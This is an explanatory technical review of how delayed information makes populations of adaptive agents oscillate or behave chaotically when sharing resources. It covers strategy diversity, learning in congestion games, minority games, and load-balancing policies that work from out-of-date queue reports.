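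The bursts arise because many strategy mixes are stable. When the load is steady, a report 5 units old and one 45 units old contain the same information, so the agents using them earn the same reward. The reward mechanism then doesn't favor any mix over another, a property that Youssefmir and Huberman call neutral adaptability. Agents continue to switch strategies, and the mix drifts randomly until it enters the unstable region. Oscillations then start, some strategies earn more than others, and the reward mechanism pushes the mix back into the stable region.

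To follow this process in detail, Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 2,000 agents with only three strategies, whose delays were 0, 3 and 5. They included the zero delay to ensure that some mixes would be stable. The stable region was large. In one run, they traced the mix from time 4,800 to time 6,600. It wandered without clear direction until it left the stable region, and after the burst it was back inside.

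The two runs differed in the strategy switching rate. Bursts were rare but took a long time to fade at γ = 0.01, and were more frequent and shorter at γ = 0.2. Rapid switching corrects a bad mix sooner but also makes a good mix drift away faster.

If half of *N* agents use a strategy that earns the same as the rest, its share typically drifts by roughly √(γ*T*/2*N*) over a time *T*. With 2,000 agents, this is about 7 percentage points over 100 time units at γ = 0.2 and 1.6 points at γ = 0.01. The time the mix takes to drift a given distance is proportional to *N*/γ.

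Doubling the population therefore only doubles the typical time between bursts. This effect is much weaker than the effect of size on escapes from a poor allocation, because nothing pulls a drifting strategy mix back while it remains in the stable region. Youssefmir and Huberman note that stability improves more slowly with population size than the usual averaging out of random fluctuations would suggest.

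Bursts can occur without neutral adaptability. If agents sometimes choose a strategy at random, the mix tends towards equal shares for all strategies. Youssefmir and Huberman point out that this makes bursts more likely if the equal mix is unstable. The equal mix is barely stable with delays from 5 to 45, so occasional random choices should help stabilize the system, but with delays from 5 to 35 they would push the population towards instability.

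Youssefmir and Huberman also suggest that the same process might explain why volatile days cluster in stock returns and exchange rates. They do not test this, and they acknowledge that bursts in exchange rates during high inflation might instead come from outside shocks that the market amplifies. A record of calm and turbulent periods is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Differing preferences and differing switching costs

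Agents can also differ in their preferences. Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents that all had data 10 time units old but used 20 strategies, each of which added a different fixed bias between −1 and 1 to the estimated advantage of resource 1. According to their equations, the population settles where both resources have the same payoff, but the simulation again produced bursts.

*Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* (Thomas and Sycara, 1998) reached a less favorable conclusion about preferences. It stabilized populations by adding a bias to each agent's expected payoffs, and compared biases that represent preferences with biases that represent the transaction costs of switching resources. For an infinite number of agents, it proved that differing preferences move the fixed point away from that of the unbiased system and so guarantee suboptimal performance.

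The Huberman–Hogg equation suggests that diverse biases can stabilize the population because, if they are normally distributed around zero, they affect it in the same way as more payoff uncertainty. In the standard example, where the payoff uncertainty σ is 0.25, biases with a standard deviation of about 1.4 have the same effect as raising σ to 1. This stabilizes the population at every delay but moves it further from the best allocation.

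The two results are compatible if Thomas and Sycara's biases stay fixed. In Youssefmir and Huberman's version, agents can change their biases, and the reward mechanism corrects the allocation. If resource 1 has a higher payoff, agents biased towards it receive larger rewards and other agents adopt their bias, so more agents move to resource 1 until the payoffs are equal. Rewards thus compensate for both the biases and the errors caused by uncertainty, but only while agents continue to compare strategies.

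Giving agents different switching costs worked better in Thomas and Sycara's analysis. An agent with a switching cost moves only if it expects to gain more than this cost. Suppose agents' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 payoff units. If the other resource seems better by 1 unit, a tenth of the agents that reconsider will move, and if it seems better by 0.1, only a hundredth will. The population therefore reacts in proportion to the imbalance, as the hundred jobs did under the gentler rule. Movement stops only when the payoffs are equal, so the fixed point doesn't change.

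Thomas and Sycara proved that, with infinitely many agents, these costs make the system a contraction mapping. Each step reduces the distance between any two states by at least a fixed proportion, so the population converges on a single point wherever it starts. In their simulations, differing costs gave stability and nearly optimal payoffs under certain conditions.

A finite population may stop slightly short of the fixed point, because the remaining gain from switching is smaller than even the lowest switching cost. The costs must also vary enough to keep the system stable at a given delay. If they ranged from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the same imbalance would move ten times as many agents, and even the gentler rule becomes unstable when too many of them respond to old reports.

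In a companion paper, *Heterogeneity, Root-finding, and Decentralization*, Thomas and Sycara (1998) use such a population to find a root, which here is the point where the difference between the payoffs is zero. A central program would calculate how many agents should move at each step. Agents that respond differently to the same payoff signal can produce approximately the right number without communicating. Thomas and Sycara applied this to Newton's method, a standard root-finding technique, and to Gallager's algorithm, which routes several kinds of traffic through a network. Their simulations gave results comparable to those of the original algorithms, but someone has to choose the spread of responses to suit the problem.

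### Who supplies the strategies?

Klein and colleagues object to all remedies that rely on carefully designed agents, including Hogg's 1998 scheme and work on minority games, in which agents gain by choosing what most others do not. In an open system, agents belong to many owners, so nobody can ensure that they will adopt strategies that prevent oscillation. Klein and colleagues would rather change the resources, for instance by having busy ones reject some requests at random.

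One reply is that selection by payoff needs no central designer. An owner who sees that another strategy earns more has a reason to adopt it, whether or not this helps anyone else. In Hogg's scheme, as Klein and colleagues describe it, agents start with a range of delays, and those that earn most survive and reproduce. Resource use then settles at nearly optimal values "under some conditions". If owners copy successful strategies in the same way, the population could stabilize without anyone intending it.

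But rewards can only spread strategies that somebody already uses. The run with 100 strategies began with 1 percent of the agents spread over 99 alternatives, which happened to cover a wide enough range. An open system with many owners may still lack such a range if most of them use the same software, default settings or language model. If every available delay were between 5 and 10 time units, no mix of them would stabilize the standard example, even if agents copied the most profitable one.

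Rewards also don't preserve the variety of strategies in calm periods. In a finite population without safeguards, strategies that earn the same gradually disappear by chance, and the reward mechanism cannot bring back a strategy that has no users. Youssefmir and Huberman prevented this in the simulation with 100 strategies by not letting agents leave a strategy with fewer than five users, which reserved places for about 500 of the 5,000 agents. The simulation's diversity therefore came partly from this rule, which nobody could enforce in an open system.

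Whether rewards work quickly enough depends mainly on γ. At a delay of 2 in the standard example, even an agent that was always on the better resource would earn at most about 12 percent more than the average. A useful strategy that starts with one agent in 10,000 and has a steady 10 percent advantage needs about 46/γ time units to reach 1 percent of agents.

At γ = 1, as in the published run, this growth takes 46 time units, or a few cycles of the oscillation at a delay of 5. At γ = 0.01, it takes 4,600. Real programs could adapt even more slowly, because choosing a server takes a moment while changing how they choose may require new code. If agents reconsider their server every second on average but compare strategies only once a day, the same growth takes 46 days, and conditions may well have changed by then.

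If owners responded more strongly to success, for example by all adopting whichever strategy did best last week, the change would be faster, but the herding could move from resources to strategies. The mechanism in the 1991 paper responds less strongly, since a strategy that earns 10 percent more than average attracts only 10 percent more agents than it would in proportion to its current share.

Late information about strategies adds to this danger. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work on replicator equations with delays, including a proof by Wesson and colleagues (2016) that a long enough delay can produce limit cycles between two strategies. The paper studies agents that learn from experience while an institution reacts late to their overall behavior. It concludes that reactivity to delayed signals, rather than learning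 itself, destabilizes such a system. If owners learn late which strategies earn high rewards and then react strongly, the reward mechanism could itself cause oscillation.

The reply to Klein and colleagues therefore only partly succeeds. Self-interested agents can find a stabilizing mix without anyone planning it, but they need a suitable range of strategies, timely information about what each one earns and a way to keep rare strategies in use. Keeping them in use would barely reduce rewards in calm periods, when all delays earn the same, but for the same reason no owner gains by doing it.

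## Agents that predict and learn

The agents in the basic model treat old reports as current, and the reward mechanism only lets them switch to reports of a different age. A cleverer agent could forecast current use from past reports, or learn from how its earlier choices turned out. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman found in their 1989 simulations that overly clever rules can cause chaos. In *Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents* (1990), they studied agents that forecast resource use.

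### Forecasts from old reports

Whether forecasts damp an oscillation depends on how agents make them. The figures here are new calculations for the standard example, not results from the 1990 paper.

A simple way for agents to predict current use is to extend the trend. An agent whose latest report is τ old compares it with a report twice as old and assumes that the change has continued. If use of resource 1 rose from 55 to 60 percent between the two reports, the agent forecasts 65 percent. In a regular oscillation, this forecast is more accurate than the latest report only if the period is more than six times the delay. In faster oscillations, the load has often changed direction since the report. The oscillations that delay first causes have periods between two and four times the delay, so for them the forecast is less accurate than the latest report.

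The population becomes less stable when agents extrapolate trends from the reports they receive. With σ = 0.25, the critical delay falls from 0.57 to 0.34 if half the agents extrapolate and to 0.23 if they all do. With σ = 1, the population is stable at every delay if agents act on reports as received, but it starts to oscillate at a delay of about 1.4 if they all extrapolate.

Accurate forecasts help stabilize the system because they are as good as current reports. If about 35 percent of the agents forecast accurately, they stabilize the example with σ = 0.25, just as the same share of agents with current reports would.

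A forecast can become less accurate as more agents use it. Suppose the hundred jobs receive a report, five rounds old, that shows 60 jobs on the first server. If a tenth of the jobs there have left each round since, a single job that accounts for this correctly calculates that about 35 remain and joins them. But if every job had made the same forecast, none would have left, so the server would still have 60 jobs and more would now join.

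A forecast that everyone uses stays accurate only if it accounts for its own effect, as the price expectations Muth attributed to farmers do. To make such a forecast, each agent would need to know how many others forecast, what method they use, and how strongly they react.

Agents who follow their own incentives don't necessarily forecast in ways that suit the group. *Financial Markets Can Be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria* simulates a market whose traders choose how often to revise their forecasts. They settle on rapid revision because it is the only rate that no trader has reason to abandon when everyone uses it. Prices then vary more than they would at other rates.

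### Learning which route costs less

Learning agents don't need a model of each other. They become more likely to repeat choices that worked well. Most of the theory concerns congestion games, in which a resource becomes worse for each user as more agents use it. Agents in these games are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium if they move one at a time and only when the move leaves them better off, but not if several move at once.

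Suppose a large population chooses between two routes (or two servers) in every round. The total traffic is *N*, and a share *x* of it takes route 1. The cost to each user is *c*₁ = (1 − *b*)*Nx* on route 1 and *c*₂ = *bN*(1 − *x*) on route 2. The costs are equal when *x* = *b*, so *b* is the equilibrium share.

The agents use multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm. Each agent has a probability of choosing each route. After every round, it multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, then rescales them to add up to 1. The learning rate ε lies between 0 and 1. If all the agents start with the same probabilities, the share on route 1 becomes

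*x*′ = *x*(1 − ε)^*c*₁ / [*x*(1 − ε)^*c*₁ + (1 − *x*)(1 − ε)^*c*₂].

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − ε)^*c*₁ leaves only the cost difference, *c*₂ − *c*₁ = *N*(*b* − *x*). With *a* = *N* ln(1/(1 − ε)), the rule simplifies to

*x*′ = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) exp(*a*(*x* − *b*))).

The number *a* measures how strongly the population reacts, and it grows with both the traffic and the learning rate. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analyze this rule in detail. If *x* is a small distance *y* from *b*, the next distance is approximately

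*y*′ = *y*[1 − *ab*(1 − *b*)].

When *ab*(1 − *b*) is more than 2, the population corrects its error by more than twice the necessary amount and ends up further from the equilibrium, on the other side. The equilibrium therefore loses stability when *a* exceeds 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)), which is 8 when *b* = 0.5. The version of the Huberman–Hogg model with simultaneous revisions becomes unstable for the same reason.

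### Cycles, chaos and what they cost

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, gave what they believed to be the first formal proof that multiplicative weights can fail to converge in a congestion game, using just two agents and two routes. If the routes are identical and the learning rate is very high, then from almost every starting point where the agents have the same probabilities as each other, both end up swinging between the routes in a cycle. With unequal routes and an even higher rate, there are cycles of every length and Li–Yorke chaos, in which the paths from any two of an uncountable set of starting points repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

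Chotibut and colleagues extended the result to large populations. With *b* = 0.5, the population settles at equilibrium if *a* is at most 8. Above 8, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of two rounds. For any other *b*, Li–Yorke chaos appears once *a* is large enough. In their computed example with *b* = 0.7, the cycle lengthens from two rounds to four as *a* grows, and then the motion becomes chaotic. The general theorem guarantees that chaotic paths exist, but not that most starting points lead to one.

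Routes in this game only get worse as they become more crowded, which would rule out chaos in the Huberman–Hogg equation with a single delay. The hump needed for chaos comes instead from the learning rule. Agents update their probabilities of choosing each route by multiplying the old ones, so when hardly anyone uses route 1, even a large advantage attracts few agents to it in the next round.

Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average share on route 1 always converges to *b*, even when the dynamics are chaotic, so an operator who checked only average load would wrongly conclude that the routes were in balance. Each round changes the logarithm of the odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), by −*a*(*x* − *b*). Since this logarithm stays within bounds, the deviations from *b* must average to zero over time.

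The average cost does reveal the problem. Relative to its value at equilibrium, which is the lowest possible, it is

1 + (variance of *x*) / (*b*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 10, the share alternates between about 14 and 86 percent, and the average cost is 50 percent above the minimum. At *a* = 20, nearly everyone switches routes every round, and the average cost is close to its maximum of twice the minimum.

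Differences between agents do not necessarily prevent chaos. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) let agents differ in their learning rates and initial probabilities. They prove that chaos still occurs if the routes have different costs and all agents learn fast enough, and they illustrate this with 999 types of agent. The average load again converges to equilibrium, although the average for a single type may not. In their simulations, costs were sometimes lower under chaos than under a regular cycle.

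A spread of learning rates is less effective than a spread of delays at stabilizing the population. Near equilibrium, the population is stable if the average of *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) over all agents is below 2, where *a*ᵢ is the reaction strength of agent *i* and *x*ᵢ its probability of taking route 1. Slow learners lower this average, but they still push the population in the same direction as everyone else, whereas agents with reports of different ages can push it in opposite directions.

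Whether agents converge or become chaotic also depends on the details of the learning rule. Palaiopanos and colleagues also studied a variant that multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost, and proved that it converges in every congestion game if ε is small enough to keep this factor positive. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares several rules that become identical when agents learn in tiny steps, and shows that in the same two-route game these rules range from convergence to chaos. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds that gradually forgetting old outcomes can prevent chaos when all agents are alike.

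### How fast is too fast?

The practical importance of these theorems depends on how costs grow with traffic. Chotibut and colleagues show that any fixed learning rate, however small, leads to instability once there is enough traffic, but their model keeps the routes the same as traffic grows. If an operator added capacity in proportion to traffic, costs would not rise and neither would *a*.

Agents can instead scale costs so that a route costs 1 when everyone uses it. With two equal routes, *a* then exceeds 8 only if a route that everyone uses loses more than 98 percent of its weight in one round. Few designers would make agents react that strongly.

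*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) argues that such scaling is a form of global fine-tuning, because agents must know the maximum possible congestion. Agents that respond to the absolute delays they experience can exceed the stability threshold. The paper also proves Li–Yorke chaos for other common learning algorithms, including projected gradient descent. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) finds chaos when agents' learning depends on their perception of risk.

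The usual remedy is to lower the learning rate over time. Chotibut and colleagues point out that a large population may behave chaotically for a very long time before the rate is low enough, and that steady growth in traffic can keep it chaotic forever.

In *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026) study commuters who adjust their departure times from day to day to avoid a bottleneck. They prove that a broad class of adjustment rules is unstable even when commuters differ in how much they mind being early or late. But they note that real traffic does not show this instability, so something in the models must be wrong or missing.

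### When the costs arrive late

These learning models resemble the delayed-information models in that agents act on the last outcome, which predates everyone's response to it. But the delay is always exactly one round, which is also the interval between decisions, so the models cannot separate the effect of the information's age from that of the revision rate. All agents also move together, and they learn how both routes performed, including the one they did not take.

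A longer delay makes instability much easier to reach. The table gives new calculations for two equal routes. The last column shows how much of its weight a completely full route, with its cost scaled to 1, must lose in one round to destabilize the equilibrium.

| Extra rounds of delay | Largest stable *a* | Loss of weight at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 1 | 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 43% |
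| 20 | 0.31 | 14% |

One extra round halves the limit, and with 20 extra rounds even quite cautious learners oscillate. Near equilibrium, these agents behave like the hundred jobs under the gentler rule, because each report changes their existing probabilities instead of making them choose again.

Delay can also destabilize continuous learning. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* analyzes a replicator equation in which agents imitate others based on old payoffs, and proves that a mixed equilibrium is stable at short delays and unstable at long ones. However, *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by Iijima (2012) in which delay leaves the equilibrium stable.

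Recent research combines learning with prediction. An "optimistic" learner counts its latest reward one extra time, as a forecast of the next. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, tested this idea on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If rewards arrive *m* rounds late and the learner counts the latest one *n* extra times, the players' distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks according to the sign of

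*m* − *n* + ½.

Without delay, ordinary learners (*n* = 0) spiral outwards and optimistic ones (*n* = 1) spiral inwards. A delay of one round makes the optimistic learners spiral outwards too. With a delay of *m* rounds, setting *n* = *m* + 1 restores convergence. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for a wide class of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss.

Extra prediction works here because the players also learn more slowly. The proof divides the learning rate by (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)/2, which is 66 for a delay of *m* = 10 rounds. Slower learning makes the swings last much longer than the delay, and extending a trend improves a forecast when swings are that slow.

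The method requires players to know the delay, but the algorithm in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) does not. It keeps each new choice close to several earlier ones, including those whose results have just arrived. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much worse a player does than with the best single choice in hindsight. When both players in a zero-sum game use the algorithm, regret grows only with the largest number of results outstanding at once, and no algorithm can improve on this in general. The algorithm also gives the best possible guarantee against an arbitrary opponent.

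Low regret in a zero-sum game ensures only that the players' average choices approach equilibrium, so their actual choices may continue to oscillate. These results also assume that every player uses the same algorithm, so they do not show that a crowd of independently designed programs will settle down.

### Chaos without crowding

Learning can produce chaos even without delays or a shared resource to overcrowd. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed this in 2002 with two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Sato and Crutchfield explain and extend this result in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*. The players never forget, and they learn so gradually that their probabilities of choosing each move change smoothly. If ties are worth nothing, the motion is regular. If a tie gives one player a small reward and the other an equal penalty, some starting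 probabilities lead to chaos. Unlike the agents on the two routes, these players do not overshoot, but each adapts to an opponent that is also adapting.

This chaos is less harmful than chaos in a congestion game. Bielawski and colleagues note that the players in the zero-sum game still get their best guaranteed payoff on average, whereas agents on crowded routes all lose. Sato and Crutchfield find that forgetting can also lead to limit cycles and new forms of chaos.

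Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learning in games with random payoffs and many possible actions. They found that the range of conditions in which learning reaches a stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. However, random payoffs are a poor model of choosing between servers or routes, where everyone has the same reason to avoid crowds.

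### El Farol and the minority game

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur posed a puzzle about self-defeating forecasts. People decide each week whether to go to the El Farol bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 percent of them go. Any forecast they all share proves wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd. In Arthur's simulation, agents had different forecasting rules and relied on those that had worked well. Attendance never settled, but its average stayed close to 60 percent. Bielawski and colleagues present their theorem on averages as a formal version of this finding. Researchers have since given Arthur's puzzle to language models.

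The minority game is a simpler version that physicists have studied in detail. An odd number of agents, *N*, choose between two sides each round, and those on the less popular side win. Everyone sees which side won in each of the last *m* rounds, so there are 2^*m* possible histories. A strategy is a table that specifies a choice for every history. Each agent receives a few random strategies at the start, usually two, and each round uses the one that would have won most often so far.

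When *m* is small, many agents hold the same strategies. With *m* = 2, there are only 16 possible strategies, so among 1,001 agents with two strategies each, more than a hundred hold any given one. If side A wins after a particular history, strategies that choose A after that history gain a point, and many agents switch to them. The next time the history occurs, these agents crowd onto A and lose. They are all responding to what happened the last time the history occurred, which may have been several rounds earlier.

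Wong, Lim and Gao, in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, find that swings in this crowded phase grow in proportion to *N*, while those of coin-tossing agents grow only in proportion to √*N*. The swings shrink as *m* increases, until the number of histories reaches about 0.3*N*, which for 1,001 agents is a memory of about eight rounds. With longer memories, the swings slowly approach those of coin-tossing agents.

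Wong and colleagues then gave each agent's strategies random head starts in their scores. This greatly reduced the swings in the crowded phase, and doubling their measure of diversity halved the variance over a wide range. Agents with the same strategies no longer switched at the same moment, because an agent switches only when its strategies have nearly equal scores. Every agent updates the scores in the same way, so the head starts never disappear. Random drift therefore does not erode this diversity, though it can eliminate strategies under the reward mechanism.

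Different starting preferences also help in the two-route game, though they do not rule out chaos there. If half the agents initially take route 1 with a probability of 95 percent and the other half with a probability of 5 percent, *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) is about 0.05 for every agent instead of 0.25, and the largest stable *a* rises from 8 to about 42. Agents with firm preferences hardly respond to a small imbalance, but they still overshoot if they learn fast enough.

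## Load balancing with out-of-date reports

In the models so far, agents can switch resources whenever they reconsider. Research on load balancing, or spreading jobs over several servers, covers jobs that wait in a queue and rarely move once in it. It also quantifies how old a report can be before using it is worse than ignoring it.

### Why the shortest queue attracts a crowd

In the standard model, jobs arrive at random times at a group of identical servers. Each server handles one job at a time, in order of arrival, and takes one unit of time per job on average. The load is the arrival rate divided by the total service capacity. If each job goes to a server chosen at random, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(1 − load), which is 10 units at a load of 0.9. Much of this time is avoidable, because some servers are idle while jobs queue at others.

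The join-the-shortest-queue policy sends each new job to the server with the fewest jobs. If the job counts are current, a server that runs low soon gets more work. Islam (2017), in *Network Load Balancing Methods*, cites Winston's proof that no other policy completes more jobs by a given time in this model, provided nobody knows in advance how long a job will take.

With old reports, the same policy causes herding. Suppose 100 servers have a load of 0.9 and report their queue lengths once per unit of time. About 90 jobs arrive between reports. If five servers were empty at the last report, all of these jobs go to those five, so each receives about 18 jobs in the time it takes to complete one. After the next report, new jobs go elsewhere, but the surplus jobs stay where they are while other servers run out of work.

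Mitzenmacher (2000), in *How Useful is Old Information?*, compares this to supermarket customers rushing to a newly opened checkout. He also cites the developers of TranSend, a network service that ran on a cluster of machines, who saw "rapid oscillations in queue lengths" because the system updated its load information only periodically.

### Two random choices

Mitzenmacher's remedy is for each job to pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter reported queue. He first tested it with a bulletin board that shows each server's queue length and updates only every *T* units of time.

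The arithmetic shows why two choices prevent the worst herding. Let *S*ᵢ be the share of servers that the board shows with at least *i* jobs. A new job goes to a server shown with exactly *i* jobs if the shorter of its two queues has length *i*, which has probability *S*ᵢ² − *S*ᵢ₊₁². Dividing by the share of such servers, *S*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ₊₁, and multiplying by the load λ gives the arrival rate at each of them:

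λ(*S*ᵢ + *S*ᵢ₊₁).

Neither share can exceed 1, so no server receives jobs at more than twice the average rate. At a load of 0.9, the limit is 1.8 jobs per unit of time. Since a busy server completes one job in that time, its queue grows by at most 0.8 jobs per unit of time on average, however old the report. With three choices, the limit is three times the average rate, and with all 100 servers as choices, it is 100 times the average rate.

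In Mitzenmacher's simulations of 100 servers at a load of 0.9, jobs took an average of 3.2, 4.9 and 6.7 time units when the queue lengths they saw were exactly 1, 5 and 10 units old, respectively. Random choice averages 10 units at any delay. *Interpreting Stale Load Information* (Dahlin, 1998) compares policies on one of Mitzenmacher's workloads with periodic reports. Joining the shortest reported queue of all 100 is much better than two choices only if reports arrive more often than every 0.1 units, and it soon becomes much worse as the interval grows. Two choices beat random choice up to an interval of about 36, but at an interval of 100, random choice is twice as good.

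With fewer servers, choosing the shortest reported queue continues to beat random choice when reports are older. With 100 servers, Mitzenmacher found it worse than random choice even at very short reporting intervals, especially under high load. With five servers, Islam found it still better at an interval of two average service times but worse at four. With two servers at a load of 0.9, a later study found that it became worse somewhere between delays of 5 and 10 service times. The simulations differ in load and in how reports age, but the trend is consistent with the fact that the shortest of *n* queues can attract up to *n* times its fair share.

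A job acting in its own interest may do better by not limiting itself to two choices. Mitzenmacher let some selfish jobs read the whole board and join the shortest queue while the rest kept to two choices. With information one unit old, a selfish 1 percent took 2.2 units on average and the others 3.2. At a delay of 5, the advantage disappeared once 5 percent of jobs were selfish. When 25 percent were selfish, they took 7.2 units and the others 5.7. At a delay of 10, even a selfish 1 percent did slightly worse than the rest. Old reports therefore partly discourage selfishness. At a delay of 10, however, a small selfish group had less variable times, which could matter more than the average to a job with a deadline.

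### Reports of different ages

Mitzenmacher also tested a board that is always *T* time units behind. When every job saw information of the same age, the results were much like those with periodic reports. When the age instead varied randomly from job to job, following an exponential distribution with mean *T*, every policy that used the reports did far better, including joining the shortest queue. In the equations for a very large number of servers, this version also has a stable fixed point.

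When the ages of reports are exponentially distributed, jobs that arrive at almost the same moment get different reports and are sent to different servers. A few jobs get nearly current information, since about 10 percent of the ages are less than a tenth of the mean. Mitzenmacher tested how much these few matter by trying two other distributions. Ages spread evenly between *T*/2 and 3*T*/2 helped noticeably, and ages spread between 0 and 2*T* helped much more. This agrees with the Huberman–Hogg model, in which a spread of delays or a minority with current reports can stabilize the population.

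In Mitzenmacher's third version, each server updated its own entry on the board at random times, so the entries had different ages. The results again resembled those with periodic reports. All jobs arriving at a given moment still saw the same board, so they agreed on which queue was shortest. Staggering the servers' reports is therefore unlikely to help much if every job sees the same board.

### Correcting for the age of a report

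Sending each job to the shorter of two randomly chosen queues leaves most of the available information unused, and it treats a difference of one job the same as a difference of fifty. Dahlin's alternative uses the age of the report and the expected number of new jobs. Suppose two servers report 10 and 4 jobs, and clients expect 20 more before the next report. Ignoring jobs that finish, the queues will be equal if 7 new jobs go to the first server and 13 to the second, so each client picks the second with a probability of 65 percent. If clients expect only 5 new jobs, all of them should go to the second server. If they expect 200, the probability is 51.5 percent, which is close to random choice.

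This forecast accounts for its own effect, because each client assumes that the others will use the same probabilities. In Dahlin's simulations, the method matched the most aggressive policies when reports were fresh, beat existing policies by up to 60 percent when reports were moderately old, and avoided herding when they were very old. However, clients must know the arrival rate and the age of the reports, and can do badly if they get either wrong.

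When a single dispatcher places all the jobs, an easier option is to add one to a server's last reported queue each time it sends a job there. TranSend's developers stopped the oscillations in their system in essentially this way. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, this method could do substantially better than the two-choices method when there were many servers and reports were rare. Islam found that it greatly reduced delays with five servers, and that with very old reports it came close to using the servers in turn. It is less useful when many dispatchers work independently, since each can count only the jobs it has sent itself.

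### How much randomness is enough

*Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (He, Yang and Yu, 2025) examines a delay that fresher reports cannot remove. The dispatcher knows the current queue lengths, but customers take time to reach the station it chooses. In the main example, two stations are both 100 minutes away, each serves one customer per minute on average, and 1.98 customers set out per minute.

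Suppose both stations start empty and ties go to station 1. Everyone who sets out in the first 100 minutes, about 198 people, heads for station 1, because its queue stays empty until the first of them arrives. The next 198 or so head for station 2. Station 1 can serve only about 100 of the first group while they arrive, so its queue grows to nearly 100. The two queues then alternate, one growing while the other shrinks. On average, the system holds almost three times as many customers as it would without travel. Breaking ties at random delays the oscillation but doesn't prevent it.

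He and colleagues remove the oscillation by sending 55 percent of customers to the shorter queue and 45 percent to the longer one. Their plot of the queues then shows no clear oscillation, and the average number of customers is only about 11 percent higher than with the same split and no travel. The table shows their results for the average number of customers at the two stations under each policy, at a lower load of 0.9.

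| Travel time (minutes) | All to the shorter queue | Even random split | Best mix | Share sent to the shorter queue in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 18.0 | 9.9 | 100% |
| 1 | 10.8 | 18.0 | 10.8 | 100% |
| 5 | 14.8 | 18.0 | 12.7 | 68% |
| 10 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 62% |
| 20 | 32.3 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 58% |
| 100 | 134.1 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 52% |

At 10 minutes, the best mix leaves a third fewer customers waiting or being served than always choosing the shorter queue, but 40 percent more than the ideal policy without travel. At 100 minutes, the best mix is barely better than ignoring the queues.

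The best mix minimizes the total imbalance from two sources. Let χ be the extra share of customers sent to the shorter queue, which is 0.05 for the 55–45 split, and let *D* be the travel time. The extra customers can create an imbalance roughly proportional to χ*D* before their effect is visible. But a small χ corrects chance differences slowly, which leaves an imbalance roughly proportional to 1/χ. The sum of the two is smallest when χ is proportional to 1/√*D*. In the simulations at a load of 0.99, which agree well with this rule, the best χ falls from 0.059 to 0.029 when the travel time rises from 50 to 200 minutes.

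Some imbalance will remain under any policy, because the stations complete different numbers of jobs by chance while customers are travelling. He and colleagues show that when queues are long and travel times are comparable to the waits, even a dispatcher using the full history of the system could not do much better than their policy. The policy can also work through an app that only recommends stations, as long as it persuades a few more customers to choose the shorter queue.

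### Servers and network links of unequal speed

Luo and Zubeldia (2025), in *Load Balancing Policies in Heterogeneous Systems*, analyze a wide class of policies that rank queues using periodic reports. As is common in queueing theory, they call a system "stable" if its queues do not grow without limit, so a stable system can still oscillate.

A sufficient condition for stability is that, for every ranking of the queues a report might show, the server with the longest queue receives less work than it can complete, the servers with the two longest queues together do too, and so on. The condition doesn't depend on the reporting interval. Sending each job to the shortest reported queue meets the condition at any load below capacity, so old reports make the queues long but don't make them grow without limit.

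Two random choices can fail the condition when servers differ in speed. If one of ten servers is as fast as the other nine together, only 20 percent of jobs have the fast server among their two choices. The slow servers therefore receive at least 80 percent of the jobs but have only half of the capacity. At any load above 0.625, their queues grow without limit, even when the system as a whole has spare capacity. Luo and Zubeldia also show that under some policies, the queues grow without limit at one load but remain bounded at a higher one.

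Reports can be less frequent as a system approaches full load. For policies that sufficiently favor shorter queues, average delay stays close to the best possible as long as the reporting interval grows more slowly than 1/√ε, where ε is the spare capacity. If spare capacity falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the interval can grow by slightly less than a factor of ten. Queues are long near full load, so changes between reports are smaller relative to queue length. This result applies in the limit of full load and doesn't give a safe interval for a particular system.

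In fast networks, even very recent reports can be out of date. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PSP*, study how a switch in a data center should choose an output port for each packet. They simulate a network with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second and reports up to 20 microseconds old. At full capacity, the network carries about 31,000 packets of 4 kilobytes in that time. Sending each packet to a port with the lowest reported load leads to herding, while choosing ports at random keeps sending packets to ports whose links are slow or partly occupied.

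Their method sorts ports into bands by queue length. With eight bands, for example, ports in the emptiest band get a weight of 8, those in the next get 7, and so on down to 1. The switch picks a port with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose 4 of 128 ports are in the emptiest band and the rest are in the next. If the switch always chose from the emptiest band, those 4 ports would get 32 times their fair share of packets; with the weights, they get 1.14 times. If a link is slow, its queue grows and its port's weight falls.

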